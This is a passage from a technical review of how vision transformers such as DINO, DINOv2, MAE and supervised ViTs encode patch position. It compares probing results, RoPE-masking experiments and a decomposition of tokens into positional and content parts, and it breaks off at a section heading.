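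A matching task gave indirect support. The researchers used DINO's features to match points, such as an animal's tail, between 360 pairs of images. They counted a match as correct if it fell within 10% of the image's longer side of the true point. Without added context from neighbouring patches, accuracy fell from 50.1% at layer 9 to 46.1% at layer 11 for tokens, and from 52.3% to 47.1% for keys. The researchers attributed layer 9's higher accuracy to its greater sensitivity to position, which helps when several points on an object look alike. Layer 9 may also have had more useful content features, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

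### Possible causes of the decline

One explanation is that classification does not require a patch's exact grid position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a "bag of patches" model that classified images almost as well as their standard network. A class-token readout also does not use the final patch tokens.

SAM limits how much this can explain, because it classifies about as well as the supervised ViT-B and still gives 91.3% exact-position accuracy at block 11. A network trained on class labels evidently can lose exact position but doesn't have to. Something else in the training must determine whether it does, which could be the optimiser, augmentation or pre-training data. To separate these, researchers would need networks that differ in only one of them, such as two trained with SAM's recipe, one with its optimiser and one without.

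The average of the patch tokens does not depend on their order, and *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) notes that pooling is translation-invariant by design, whereas a class token can only become so through training. But pooling does not directly penalise position in individual tokens. By definition, the positional components of all cells average to zero, so they cancel in the pooled vector and never reach the classifier. Any effect on position must be indirect. For example, training with pooling encourages every token to carry information about the class, which could crowd out position. Raghu and colleagues trained networks with and without pooling using the same settings, apart from a lower learning rate for the pooled one. An exact-position probe on such a pair would directly test whether pooling affects position.

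Another explanation is that attention mixes information from different cells. Attention that favours nearby cells blurs the differences between neighbours, while attention spread over the whole image adds similar content to every token. That content varies from image to image, which makes position harder to decode.

The timing in the supervised ViT-B fits this account. Under patch shuffling, Mannes and colleagues found that attention raised the similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) in blocks 0 to 2, with the largest gain, 0.22, in block 1, and lowered it after block 3. Exact-position accuracy was 98.9% at the input to block 3 and fell rapidly from block 4. Raghu and colleagues found that heads attend both locally and globally in the lowest layers but only globally in the highest ones.

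The evidence is still circumstantial, because SSDC can change without any change in exact-position accuracy. SAM also uses attention in every block but loses very little accuracy, so mixing alone can't explain the loss, which must depend on how much each head mixes and what its values contain. Researchers could locate the loss by probing each block before attention, after attention and after the MLP. If accuracy drops mainly at the attention step, they could switch off that step's output in one block at a time and check whether position can still be decoded.

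A third possible explanation for differences between networks is that dense objectives, which make predictions for individual patches, may reward a network for retaining location information. DINOv2 learns to predict masked patches, and it retains exact position better than the supervised network in layers 5 to 8, but this advantage disappears by the last layer. The original DINO has no masked-patch task, yet it retains far more exact position at block 11 than DINOv2 does at its deepest layer, although the figures come from different preprints and probes. SAM has no dense objective and retains even more than DINO.

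High accuracy in late blocks therefore does not require a dense objective, and DINOv2 suggests that having one does not guarantee it. A dense objective may still help in the middle of the network. DINOv2 and the supervised ViT-B also differ in training data, patch size and register tokens, so comparing them cannot show that the objective caused the gap. A cleaner test would train DINOv2 with and without its masked-patch task and compare the accuracy profiles. MAE would also be useful to test because it has to reconstruct missing patches in the right places, but neither preprint includes it in its exact-position profiles.

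## Regressing coordinates on images with no preferred direction

*What DINO saw* tested MAE and ten other networks, using coordinate regressions instead of exact-position classifiers. Networks trained without labels scored far higher than most of those trained with labels or captions. These results come from one unreplicated preprint. Each regression also had very few training patches, which makes the low scores harder to interpret than the high ones.

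The researchers work with microscope images of materials. A cross-section of a powder or a battery electrode usually looks much the same from edge to edge. If a network's patch vectors still change steadily from left to right across such an image, the position signal is the likely source. This change can cause errors in software that uses the vectors to label parts of the material.

The researchers took their 100 micrographs from a collection of 22,000, using six of the most uniform categories, such as nanowires and porous sponges. They compared these with the 100 textures and 100 noise images. A drawback is that micrographs and noise look nothing like the photographs most of these networks were trained on.

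Each regression estimates patches' horizontal and vertical positions after training on about 2.5% of one image's patches. The results did not differ significantly whether the researchers took the training patches from a regular grid, at random, or from a grid with one region left out. The last case is the most demanding because the regression must estimate positions in a part of the image where it had no examples.

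### Scores at the output layer

The table gives R² for each network's output tokens. Size S means 384 channels per token and B means 768. Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects, is different from the SAM in the exact-position results.

| Network | Size | Trained with labels or captions | Position signal | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | S | No | Absolute | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
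| DINO | B | No | Absolute | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | S | No | Absolute | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | B | No | Absolute | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 | S+ | No | RoPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MAE | B | No | Absolute | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything | 256 channels | Yes | Absolute | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Supervised ViT | B | Yes | Absolute | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DeiT | B | Yes | Absolute | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
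| CLIP | B | Yes | Absolute | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | B | Yes | RoPE | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

The type of position signal does not explain the ranking, since DINOv3 and EVA02 both use RoPE but have almost opposite scores. DINOv3's score of 0.97 surprised the researchers because its developers had adjusted the position signal partly to reduce this kind of leakage. In the same preprint, a small experiment with a single attention layer confirmed that RoPE can produce a smooth coordinate ramp.

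The training objective fits the ranking better. MAE and the supervised ViT have the same number of channels and both use an absolute position signal, yet their scores on micrographs differ by 0.72. The researchers conclude that self-supervised training (training without labels) preserves position more strongly, but they do not know why. The published networks they compared also differ in training data and augmentation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

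Every network scored lower on textures than on micrographs. The preprint reports a drop of around 0.05 to 0.1 for most networks, but in its table only three of the eleven fall within that range, and the median drop is 0.14. The textures' more varied content apparently outweighed any help from their gradients of colour or depth.

Noise had a less consistent effect. Compared with micrographs, it raised the scores of both DINOv2 networks, DINOv3 and Segment Anything, and lowered the rest. The researchers suggest that the position signal is stronger in unfamiliar images, or less mixed with meaningful content. They also note that vision transformers' tokens tend to vary less for such images, so position would account for a larger share of the remaining variation. That explanation fits the four networks that improved but not DINO, whose Base version fell from 0.71 to 0.52.

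A negative R² does not mean that a network has left and right reversed. Apart from the mismatch between training and test patches that the preprint blames, overfitting alone can push a score below zero. Suppose a regression's predictions x̂ have the right average but no relation to the true coordinates x. The variance of the predictions then adds to the error, so

R² = 1 − (Var(x) + Var(x̂)) / Var(x) = −Var(x̂) / Var(x)

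EVA02 scores −0.23 on textures, the same score that predictions unrelated to the true coordinates would get if they had 23% of the coordinates' variance. A regression that finds no positional information scores zero only if it predicts the same value for every patch.

### Why Segment Anything is hard to place

Segment Anything is the exception among the networks trained with labels, scoring 0.77 on micrographs. Its developers started from an MAE network and then trained it, together with a decoder, to outline whatever object a user points to. The researchers suggest that position information may be left over from the MAE stage, or that the segmentation task may reward it, since the network has to locate an object's edges. The other networks trained with labels or captions were trained on tasks about the whole image.

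MAE's score of 0.79 seems to support the explanation that Segment Anything's position information is left over from its MAE pretraining. But Segment Anything scored 0.91 on noise, compared with 0.70 for MAE, so its later training or its different output layer must have changed how its tokens encode position. EVA02 also fits this explanation poorly, because it too began with self-supervised training on masked images but scored only 0.09. However, EVA02 differs from Segment Anything in its position signal and in what it had to predict for the masked patches, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

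Segment Anything also has an advantage unrelated to its training. Its tokens have 256 channels, a third as many as those of the Base networks, and a regression with few examples is easier to fit when it has fewer weights. A fair test would probe one MAE network before and after segmentation training, at the same layer and width. Training the same architecture from random weights on segmentation would then show whether the task can create the position code without MAE.

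### Moving a regression to another image

When the researchers applied DINOv2-S's regressions to other images without refitting them, mean R² over 100 random samples fell from 0.80 on the original micrograph to 0.59 on another micrograph and 0.49 on a texture. The 0.80 should match the 0.86 in the main comparison, which used the same network and procedure. A different draw of images may explain the gap.

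The scores on new images show that DINOv2-S encodes position in much the same way across unrelated images. If each image had its own directions for left and right, weights fitted to one image would fail on the next. This happened with the version of DINOv2 that the researchers retrained to suppress position, which scored 0.00 on the same micrograph and −0.71 on another. They attribute part of DINOv2's success to a few channels that vary strongly with position in every image.

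The fall from 0.80 to 0.59 may exaggerate how much of the code is specific to an image, because R² penalises a constant error as well as a wrong direction. If a new image's average content moves all the predictions by b standard deviations of the true coordinate, R² falls by b². A shift of 0.46 standard deviations, or about 13% of the image's width, would be enough to lower R² by 0.21, and the regression would still order the patches as well as before. Reporting the correlation between predicted and true coordinates would distinguish such a shift from a real change in the code.

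Position is also harder to decode from textures even without a transfer. DINOv2-S scored 0.70 on textures when the regression was trained on patches of the same image, so the transfer score of 0.49 is 70% of the same-image score. For the second micrograph, the corresponding share is 74%. By this rough comparison, switching to a different type of image lowers the score only slightly more than switching to another image of the same type.

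A regression fitted to one image also cannot learn which directions stay constant across images. One trained on patches from many micrographs could ignore the directions that vary, and would probably transfer better. The 0.59 for DINOv2-S is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much position information its representations share across images.

### Coarse position in DINOv2's deeper layers

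*What DINO saw* reports that DINOv2's R² stays fairly steady across layers when the regression uses all channels, although the signal in individual channels weakens with depth. The preprint describes this in words and does not list R² for each layer. Exact-position accuracy falls to about 20% at the same time, which the researchers explain as a loss of precision that leaves rough location intact.

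A short calculation shows how little R² needs to change. On DINOv2's 16 by 16 grid, 20% accuracy for the cell means about 45% for the row and 45% for the column, if errors on the two axes are independent. Bell-shaped errors would give that accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.84 cells. The row numbers have a variance of (16² − 1)/12 = 21.25, so

R² = 1 − 0.84²/21.25 ≈ 0.97

A classifier could thus lose four fifths of its accuracy while R² fell by 0.03, provided its wrong answers were close to the correct patch. If they were scattered over the whole image, R² would fall sharply too, so a steady R² is evidence that DINOv2 still encodes roughly where each patch is.

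DINOv2-B's R² of 0.76 on micrographs corresponds to a typical error of 2.3 cells on the same grid. If those errors were normally distributed, the regression would place only 3% of patches in the right cell, far below the classifiers' 20%. The two preprints used different images, which may explain some of the gap, and the apparent lack of held-out data may have inflated the classifiers' accuracy somewhat. The amount of training data is probably a larger cause, since the classifiers had 1.28 million tokens and each regression had several dozen. The regressions may therefore have extracted only part of the position information in DINOv2's tokens.

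### What the low supervised scores mean

That shortage matters most for the supervised ViT, CLIP and EVA02, whose scores are near zero. The earlier count of about 45 to 80 training patches per micrograph is for 14-pixel patches. With 16-pixel patches, the usual size for the supervised ViT-B and DeiT, the range is 34 to 62. These counts hold only if the networks received the images at full size. At the 224-pixel input usual for such classifiers, each image would have 196 patches, and 2.5% of them would give only about five for training.

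With 60 patches and 768 weights, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and standard least-squares software returns the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This solution favours directions along which the tokens vary a lot, so the regression may barely use a direction that encodes position if the tokens vary little along it.

An idealised network shows how large the effect can be. Let a coordinate with variance 1 move the token by a units along one direction, and let content add independent variation with variance s² in each of p directions. Write ρ = a²/s². With unlimited training patches, the best linear regression reaches

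R² = ρ / (1 + ρ)

With n training patches, where n is much smaller than p, the smallest-weights solution gives approximately

R² ≈ 1 − (p / (ρn + p))² − n / (ρn + p)

The second term is the part of the coordinate that the regression misses, and the third is the error in the regression's predictions that comes from content. The table gives the formula's values for 768 channels.

| ρ | Position's share of total variance | R² with unlimited patches | R² with 60 patches |
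|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 11.5% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the first row, a network with a clearly decodable coordinate gets the same 0.07 as the supervised ViT. We cannot read that network's true R² from the table, because real content does not vary equally in all directions. If content barely varied along the position direction, R² could be near 1 with enough patches and near 0 with 60, which would be an even larger gap.

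The other Base networks rule out a purely statistical explanation. DINO-B, DINOv2-B and MAE also have 768 channels, and they reached 0.71 to 0.79 with the same share of training patches. Position must therefore be much more prominent in their output tokens than in those of the supervised ViT, but the regressions cannot show that it is absent from the supervised network.

Classifiers trained on more data suggest that position information is present. Mannes and colleagues trained theirs on about 176,000 tokens per block, roughly 3,000 times as many as a regression on one micrograph uses, and their 8.1% accuracy at the supervised ViT-B's last block was well above chance. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, a supervised ViT-B and DINOv2-B both ended at about 20% accuracy, whereas the micrograph regressions gave 0.07 and 0.76 for two such networks. The three preprints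 may not have used the same supervised checkpoint, so these numbers are not exactly comparable.

Above-chance accuracy does not, however, guarantee that a network keeps coarse location. Suppose a readout predicts the correct cell 20% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the true row, so even after optimal rescaling they give an R² of 0.2² = 0.04. A supervised network that distinguished only a few distinctive cells, such as the corners, could reach 8% or 20% accuracy and still have a low R² that no amount of training data would raise much.

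Mannes and colleagues had ample data for their coordinate regressions, training on 600 images. The supervised ViT-B scored 0.992 for rows and 0.988 for columns, but at block 2, where exact position is also almost perfectly decodable. Applying the same regression to the output tokens, with patches pooled from hundreds of micrographs and some grid cells held out, would show how much coarse location information the supervised network retains. If R² rose well above 0.07 as training patches were added, position would be weak in the output but still linearly decodable.

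## Switching the position signal off: added embeddings against rotations

Probing shows how much position information a network's tokens hold, but not which part of the network put it there. To find out, Mannes and colleagues switched off the position signal inside trained networks. They found that tokens in networks with added embeddings have grid-like structure from the start, while networks with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) build it through attention over the first few blocks. If the rotations are missing from the early blocks, later blocks can rebuild part of that structure.

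Nobody has replicated these experiments. They also cover only ViT-S and ViT-B networks, nearly always with 224-pixel images, so larger models might behave differently.

### Masking a rotation

In each attention head of a ViT-B with RoPE, the patch's row sets the rotation of 16 query and key planes, and its column sets that of the other 16. Mannes and colleagues mask a plane by replacing its rotation with the identity, which leaves the query and key unturned. For patches in rows m and n, a row plane's contribution to the attention score changes from

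qₘ · R((n − m)θ) kₙ

to

qₘ · kₙ

The head still compares the content of the two patches, but the result no longer depends on how many rows separate them. The weights stay the same, so the network needs no retraining, and restoring the rotation undoes the change exactly. Researchers can mask a single axis, a range of blocks or one head. They can't do this with added embeddings after the input, because the embeddings mix with everything else in the residual stream.

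The researchers masked rotations in four networks. Three are classifiers. Naver ViT-B and naver ViT-S come from Heo and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab, and reg1-gap ViT-B has one register token and averages its patch tokens to predict the class. The fourth network, DINOv3 ViT-B, has no classification head.

Masking every rotation lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.6% to 38.8% in naver ViT-B, from 83.9% to 29.5% in reg1-gap and from 81.3% to 24.0% in naver ViT-S. Part of this loss could come from the unfamiliar change to attention, since the networks never processed unrotated patches in training. To test this, the researchers kept the rotations but assigned them to the wrong patches, using a fixed random permutation. Accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower than with masking, which suggests that the loss comes from the lack of correct positions and not simply from the absence of rotation. The test is not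 decisive, because wrong positions may themselves lower accuracy.

### Where spatial structure first appears

With patch contents shuffled, networks with added embeddings already have a clearly positive similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) at the input to block 0. The supervised ViT-B reaches 93% of its peak by block 2, and the other three reach 54 to 90%. RoPE networks start at the floor (the SSDC with no position signal) and reach 68 to 100% of their peak by block 4.

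The different starting points follow from the design, but the experiment also shows how quickly attention builds the structure. Even when SSDC is high at block 4, a linear classifier can still fail to identify a patch's exact cell. Its accuracy at that block was 16 to 32% in the four RoPE networks, compared with 90 to 100% in the four with added embeddings.

Only one pair of networks shares a training recipe: DeiT-III ViT-B, which has added embeddings, and naver ViT-B, which has RoPE. They classify with nearly the same accuracy (84.58% and 84.64%). DeiT-III's SSDC is 0.57 on entry to block 0, rises to 0.84 at blocks 5 and 6, and falls to 0.38 at block 11. Naver ViT-B's starts at 0.03 and reaches 0.46. The training recipe is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast, though one pair is not enough to measure how much the curves vary between training runs.

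The trend in RoPE networks after block 4 is less clear. In the small models that Mannes trained from scratch, SSDC kept growing with depth. In the larger published networks it fell slightly, from 0.47 at block 4 to 0.40 at block 11 in naver ViT-B and from 0.95 to 0.85 in DINOv3. Yet *What DINO saw* found that individual channels of DINOv3 became more predictive of position with depth, and it reported a coordinate R² of 0.97 at the output. Late blocks may therefore encode coordinates more precisely in some channels while similarity across the whole vector becomes slightly less grid-like.

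### Copying activations between runs

To find the components that create the structure, Mannes and colleagues used activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run of a network into another. They ran 512 images through the supervised ViT-B and naver ViT-B, once in normal order and once with patch contents shuffled. They then inserted a single attention or MLP output from the normal run into the shuffled run and calculated

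recovery = (SSDC after patching − shuffled SSDC) / (normal SSDC − shuffled SSDC)

In the supervised network, the MLP of block 0 alone closed 80 to 83% of the gap in SSDC measured after the final block. Measured after block 4, it closed 121% of the gap, so SSDC rose above its value in the normal run. In naver ViT-B, no single component had as large an effect. The attention output of block 5 closed 45% of the gap measured after block 5, and switching off attention in block 2, 3 or 4 lowered SSDC after block 4 by 0.08 to 0.09. When the patches were shuffled, attention in naver ViT-B raised SSDC in every block from 0 to 7.

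This result places the added-embedding structure largely in the first MLP. The embeddings enter before block 0 and already give the tokens some grid-like similarity, so the position signal does not originate in the MLP, which more likely strengthens that similarity. Attention also contributes in the next block, and the patching test shows only that the correct MLP output is enough to restore most of the structure.

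The shuffled run keeps its position embeddings, so part of the gap between the two runs must come from image content, which also complicates the test. Neighbouring patches look alike in the normal run but not in the shuffled one, and the copied output could restore that similarity.

The researchers tried to rule this out by copying the MLP output from a different image. SSDC after block 4 hardly changed (0.73 instead of 0.72), although classification accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 0.6%. When they shuffled the copied output among the cells, SSDC was only 0.26, so the match between output and cell matters. Image content could still explain this, because neighbouring patches look alike in any unshuffled photograph. Using the average output over many images is a better test, because most of the content cancels out. This gave an SSDC of 0.56, so position probably accounts for much of the effect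 but perhaps not all of it.

### Removing rows or columns

Masking one axis in every block removed that coordinate almost completely. The table gives the percentage accuracy of row and column classifiers at block 4; chance is 7.1%.

| Network | Intact: rows | Intact: columns | Row planes masked: rows | Row planes masked: columns | Column planes masked: rows | Column planes masked: columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
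| naver ViT-B | 65.5 | 62.6 | 7.8 | 63.4 | 71.7 | 7.8 |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 69.7 | 69.2 | 7.8 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 7.6 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 75.4 | 77.2 | 8.2 | 70.3 | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| naver ViT-S | 36.0 | 50.2 | 7.8 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 7.9 |

In naver ViT-B, masking the row planes lowered row accuracy from 65.5% to 7.8% and barely changed column accuracy. Masking 16 random planes instead gave 40.5% for rows and 42.0% for columns, so the loss depends on which planes are masked, not just how many. The researchers tried only one random set per network and did not match the turning rates of its planes to those of the row and column planes.

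Masking the random set also lowered SSDC to 0.05, compared with 0.16 without row planes and 0.23 without column planes. SSDC was lower when both coordinates were still partly decodable than when one of them had disappeared, so a fall in SSDC after masking is a poor measure of how much position information the tokens have lost.

The split is less clean in DINOv3, where masking the row planes also lowered column accuracy by 7 points at block 4. Masking them only in blocks 0 to 5 caused a larger drop in column accuracy at block 6, from 83.9% to 64.7%.

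Mannes and colleagues attribute this to how DINOv3's planes divide between the axes. But each plane turns with only one coordinate, so masking the row planes cannot directly remove column offsets. An indirect effect seems more plausible. Without row rotations, heads attend to different patches, which may disturb how they pass on column information. Elsewhere the preprint suggests that the training objective is responsible, because DINO showed the largest similar effect among the networks with added embeddings, but two networks are too few to settle this.

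### How offsets yield absolute position

Since rotations encode only offsets, a patch's absolute row and column must come from another cue, such as the border of the image. However, a border is not enough by itself. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, proved that relative encodings inside the softmax give every position the same output when all tokens are identical. If every token has the value v, then

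outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v = v Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = v

because the attention weights always sum to one. An edge patch has fewer neighbours, but the softmax gives each of them more weight, and the average stays the same. The proof concerns encodings that add a term to the attention scores. It carries over to RoPE, which also changes only the scores.

A token that differs from the patches can make border patches distinguishable from interior ones. Suppose that, in one head, each patch attends equally to the class token and to every patch in the 3 by 3 square centered on it. The class token then gets 1/10 of the attention from an interior patch, 1/7 from an edge patch and 1/5 from a corner patch. The head's output therefore depends on whether the patch lies on the border, even if all the patches are identical.

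To distinguish the left edge from the right, the head must weight one direction more heavily. Heo and colleagues point out that the learned query and key matrices can shift the rotation angles by a constant. A head can therefore attend most strongly to patches at a particular offset, such as two cells to the left.

The class and register tokens also provide a more direct cue, because these networks do not rotate them. In a row plane, the score between a patch in row m and the class token, with key k_c, is

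R(mθ)qₘ · k_c

This depends on the patch's own row rather than on an offset between two patches, because the unrotated token acts as a fixed reference point at coordinate zero.

Without these tokens, differences in patch content can still make the border detectable. For example, a head might attend to the most textured patch nearby. Patches near the border have fewer neighbours, so the most textured of those neighbours will be less textured on average. The head's output therefore depends on the distance to the border, even when patch contents are shuffled.

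Measurements by Mannes and colleagues support a role for the border. At block 4, row and column classifiers were right for 95 to 100% of patches on the edge, but only 14 to 56% of those in the interior. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge, and it was still higher at the border at block 11.

Edge rows would be somewhat easier to classify even with no stronger position signal, because a readout can confuse them with neighbours on one side only. If a readout makes symmetric errors and assigns any estimate beyond the grid to the nearest edge, an interior accuracy of p gives an edge accuracy of (1 + p)/2. Here, that edge accuracy would be 57 to 78%, well below the observed values, so the border must also carry a stronger position signal.

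The researchers then prevented patches from attending to the class and register tokens. Edge accuracy stayed between 72 and 91%, but other measures changed considerably. The table lists each value before and after blocking.

| Network | SSDC, block 4 | Exact position, block 4 | SSDC, block 11 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 0.47 → 0.26 | 28.4% → 11.5% | 0.40 → 0.38 | 84.6% → 82.8% |
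| naver ViT-S | 0.37 → 0.25 | 15.6% → 7.2% | 0.36 → 0.42 | 81.3% → 73.3% |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 0.69 → 0.40 | 31.6% → 13.5% | 0.43 → 0.46 | 83.9% → 74.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.95 → 0.19 | 31.9% → 5.5% | 0.85 → 0.54 | – |

Mannes and colleagues conclude that the border anchors absolute position and that the extra tokens add to it, mostly in early blocks. The edge results support the first claim. But blocking the extra tokens cut exact-position accuracy by more than half in every network, so they seem to matter a good deal for locating interior patches. Blocking them may also disrupt attention in other ways, since two of the classifiers lost 8 to 10 points of ImageNet accuracy.

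*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces part of the absolute position information in language models with RoPE to the mask that hides later tokens, which makes the number of available tokens grow with position. Standard vision transformers lack this source of position information because they have no such mask.

### A toy attention layer

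*What DINO saw* tested which encodings let attention produce coordinates. It trained a single attention layer with 32 channels and four heads, plus an input projection and an output MLP, to turn a fixed 32 by 32 grid of random values into horizontal and vertical coordinates. Training ran for 5,000 epochs with each encoding.

A layer with learned or sinusoidal embeddings could reproduce the coordinate ramp, as could a layer with one- or two-dimensional RoPE. A layer with no position signal could not, nor could one with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to their distance. The researchers suggest that RoPE's slowest rotations may provide the long-range signal, although they did not isolate those rotations.

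The layer failed without a position signal, which suggests that it could not memorise which random value belonged to which cell. But because the input never changed, the RoPE layer could have used a distinctive value in the grid as a reference point and computed positions from the offsets to it. The experiment therefore shows that RoPE can yield absolute coordinates, but not that the border supplies them.

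ALiBi's failure also has more than one possible explanation. Its penalty is the same in opposite directions, which makes it hard to tell left from right. In the ALiBi networks adapted from DINOv2 and DINOv3, distances also wrap around the edges of the image, so there is no border. The preprint does not specify whether the toy layer used this wrapping. If it did, the ALiBi and RoPE layers differed in whether the image had a border as well as in their encoding.

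### Rebuilding position after an interruption

Because every block applies the rotations again, later blocks can compensate when earlier ones lack them. Mannes and colleagues masked all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6. Normalised SSDC, which is 0 with no rotations and 1 in the intact network, was 0.50 to 0.71 on entry to block 11 in the four networks. Only the rotations in blocks 6 to 10 could have contributed to this recovery. The next table gives normalised SSDC at block 11 for different interruptions.

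| Blocks without rotations | naver ViT-B | DINOv3 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 4–11 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

In naver ViT-B, late rotations matter more than early ones. With rotations only in blocks 0 to 3, almost none of its grid-like similarity remained at block 11. DINOv3 kept 0.64 under the same conditions, so it carries much of its early structure forward. Repeated rotations can renew position information throughout the network, but networks differ in how much they depend on this.

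Row and column classification accuracy recovered less than SSDC. After the researchers masked one axis in blocks 0 to 5, the classifier for that axis regained only 21 to 47% of its above-chance accuracy by block 11. Rows recovered better than columns in all four networks, although the gap was small in DINOv3 and reg1-gap. The 50 to 71% recovery in SSDC therefore does not mean that the same share of position information returned.

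Networks with added embeddings have no comparable later source of position information. With the embeddings set to zero, SSDC stays at the floor in every block, as permutation equivariance requires. A more informative test removes positional features at block 2, when other traces of position remain in the tokens. SSDC shows no lasting recovery in that test either.

To identify the heads that rebuild position, the researchers kept one head's rotations off in blocks 6 to 11 while the others recovered. In naver ViT-B, doing this to the head with the largest effect on SSDC reduced row accuracy by 5.2 points and column accuracy by 0.1. For one head in DINOv3, column accuracy fell by 9.3 points and row accuracy by 0.9. Most of the leading heads mainly affected one axis, but one DINOv3 head affected both about equally. The top head in naver ViT-S affected neither by more than the probe's noise of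 about 1.2 points.

In this experiment, a "head" means the six heads that share a number across six consecutive blocks. These heads have separate weights, so the result does not identify a single component that rebuilds rows or columns. Masking one head in one block at a time would locate the effect more precisely. The researchers also compared how far the heads attend across the image, but the comparison did not explain what the rebuilding heads compute.

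These heads also affect classification. With the rotations switched off in blocks 0 to 5, masking the head with the largest effect on SSDC lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points in naver ViT-B, 5.7 in reg1-gap and 7.6 in naver ViT-S. No other head had a larger effect on accuracy in any of the three networks. Choosing one head at random in each network would find the most important head in all three only once in 12 × 12 × 6 = 864 times. An earlier run on another 5,000 images gave similar losses. With the early rotations in place, masking the same heads lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the networks depend on them much less in normal operation.

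### A network with both signals

Mannes and colleagues also tested a hybrid ViT-B from Heo and colleagues that has both added embeddings and RoPE. With the rotations switched off, SSDC stayed close to or above the intact level through block 6, then fell to 0.09 at block 11, compared with 0.43 in the intact network. With the embeddings switched off, SSDC remained at the floor until block 3, then climbed to 0.42. Even within the same model, the embeddings support the early structure while the rotations support the late structure.

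The hybrid also shows that a network can need more than decodable position to classify well. At block 4, a linear classifier identified the exact cell of 85.1% of patches in the intact network and 88.6% with every rotation masked. Yet masking the rotations cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. Without rotations, naver ViT-B had no position signal at all and reached a similar 38.8%, so the hybrid's embeddings evidently could not replace its rotations.

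One likely reason is that the hybrid's heads learned to use rotations to select patches at particular offsets. An added embedding leaves the coordinates in the token, but heads need suitable query and key matrices to turn those coordinates into the same attention pattern. Masking the rotations does not train the network to form those matrices.

Position may also become less readable after block 4, since SSDC collapses in the later blocks. Exact-position probes at blocks 8 and 11 could test this. If probe accuracy stayed high, the late tokens would still contain position information that the hybrid fails to use. If probe accuracy fell, the loss of position information could explain part of the drop in classification performance.

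## Separating position from content by averaging over images

Masking a position signal changes everything the network computes afterwards. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* avoids this by splitting the tokens without changing the network. It averages the tokens at each grid cell over images to get a part that depends only on position, then subtracts that average to leave a part that varies with the image. Linear probes find no position in the second part, but the subtraction guarantees this for any network, so the result does not show that the network keeps position and content separate. The shape of the positional part and the way attention uses both parts are more informative, but that evidence comes from two unreplicated preprints and covers only two networks.

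### The decomposition

Let h(x, p) be the token for image x at grid cell p in some layer. Averages over images and cells define three parts:

μ = average of h(x, p) over all images and cells

pos(p) = average of h(x, p) over images − μ

res(x, p) = h(x, p) − μ − pos(p)

The original token is the sum of the overall mean μ, the positional component pos(p) and the content residual res(x, p). The researchers computed these parts at every layer of the supervised ViT-B and DINOv2 networks in their exact-position tests, using the same 5,000 images.

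For any one cell, the residuals average to zero over the images, because pos(p) already contains their average. The positional component is the same for every image, so

average over x of pos(p) · res(x, p) = pos(p) · 0 = 0

In this sense the two parts are orthogonal, and the variance of the tokens splits exactly between them:

average ‖h − μ‖² = average ‖pos‖² + average ‖res‖²

In a small example, two images, A and B, each have a left cell and a right cell, and each cell's token has two entries. The mean of all four tokens is (4, 5).

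| Image and cell | Token | Positional component | Content residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | (7, 6) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B, left | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| A, right | (5, 8) | (−2, 0) | (3, 3) |
| B, right | (−1, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−3, −3) |

The left tokens average (6, 5) and the right tokens (2, 5), so their positional components are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). These components account for 4 of the 14 units of variance. In the left cell, the dot product of the positional and content parts is 2 for image A and −2 for image B. The average is zero, although the two parts are not at right angles in either token. This test of orthogonality can therefore give an average of zero even when position and content share directions in the vector.

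The method comes from work on language models by Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They divide the residual further. Each text gets its own average, ctx(x), taken over all positions, and a remainder contains whatever the separate averages cannot explain:

h(x, p) = μ + pos(p) + ctx(x) + remainder(x, p)

In the example, ctx is (2, 2) for image A and (−2, −2) for image B. The remainder for A's left token is (1, 1) − (2, 2) = (−1, −1). This is not zero because switching images moves the right token three times as far as the left one, so the effect of content depends on position. The three-part split counts this interaction as content. In real images, the remainder also includes what each patch shows, so its size does not measure the interaction. Song and Zhong found that the remainder was not negligible in language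 models and left its interactions to future work.

They also measured the angle between the positional and context parts. In GPT-2 and BERT, the cosine similarity was about 0.04 to 0.05, below their baseline of 0.1 for random vectors. In Llama 2 it reached 0.32 on text from Wikipedia. Averaging does not force these angles to be close to 90 degrees, and in the example above the cosine is 0.71. The small values for GPT-2 and BERT are therefore a finding about those networks, unlike the zero average dot product, which averaging guarantees.

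### Why a linear probe of the residual scores at chance

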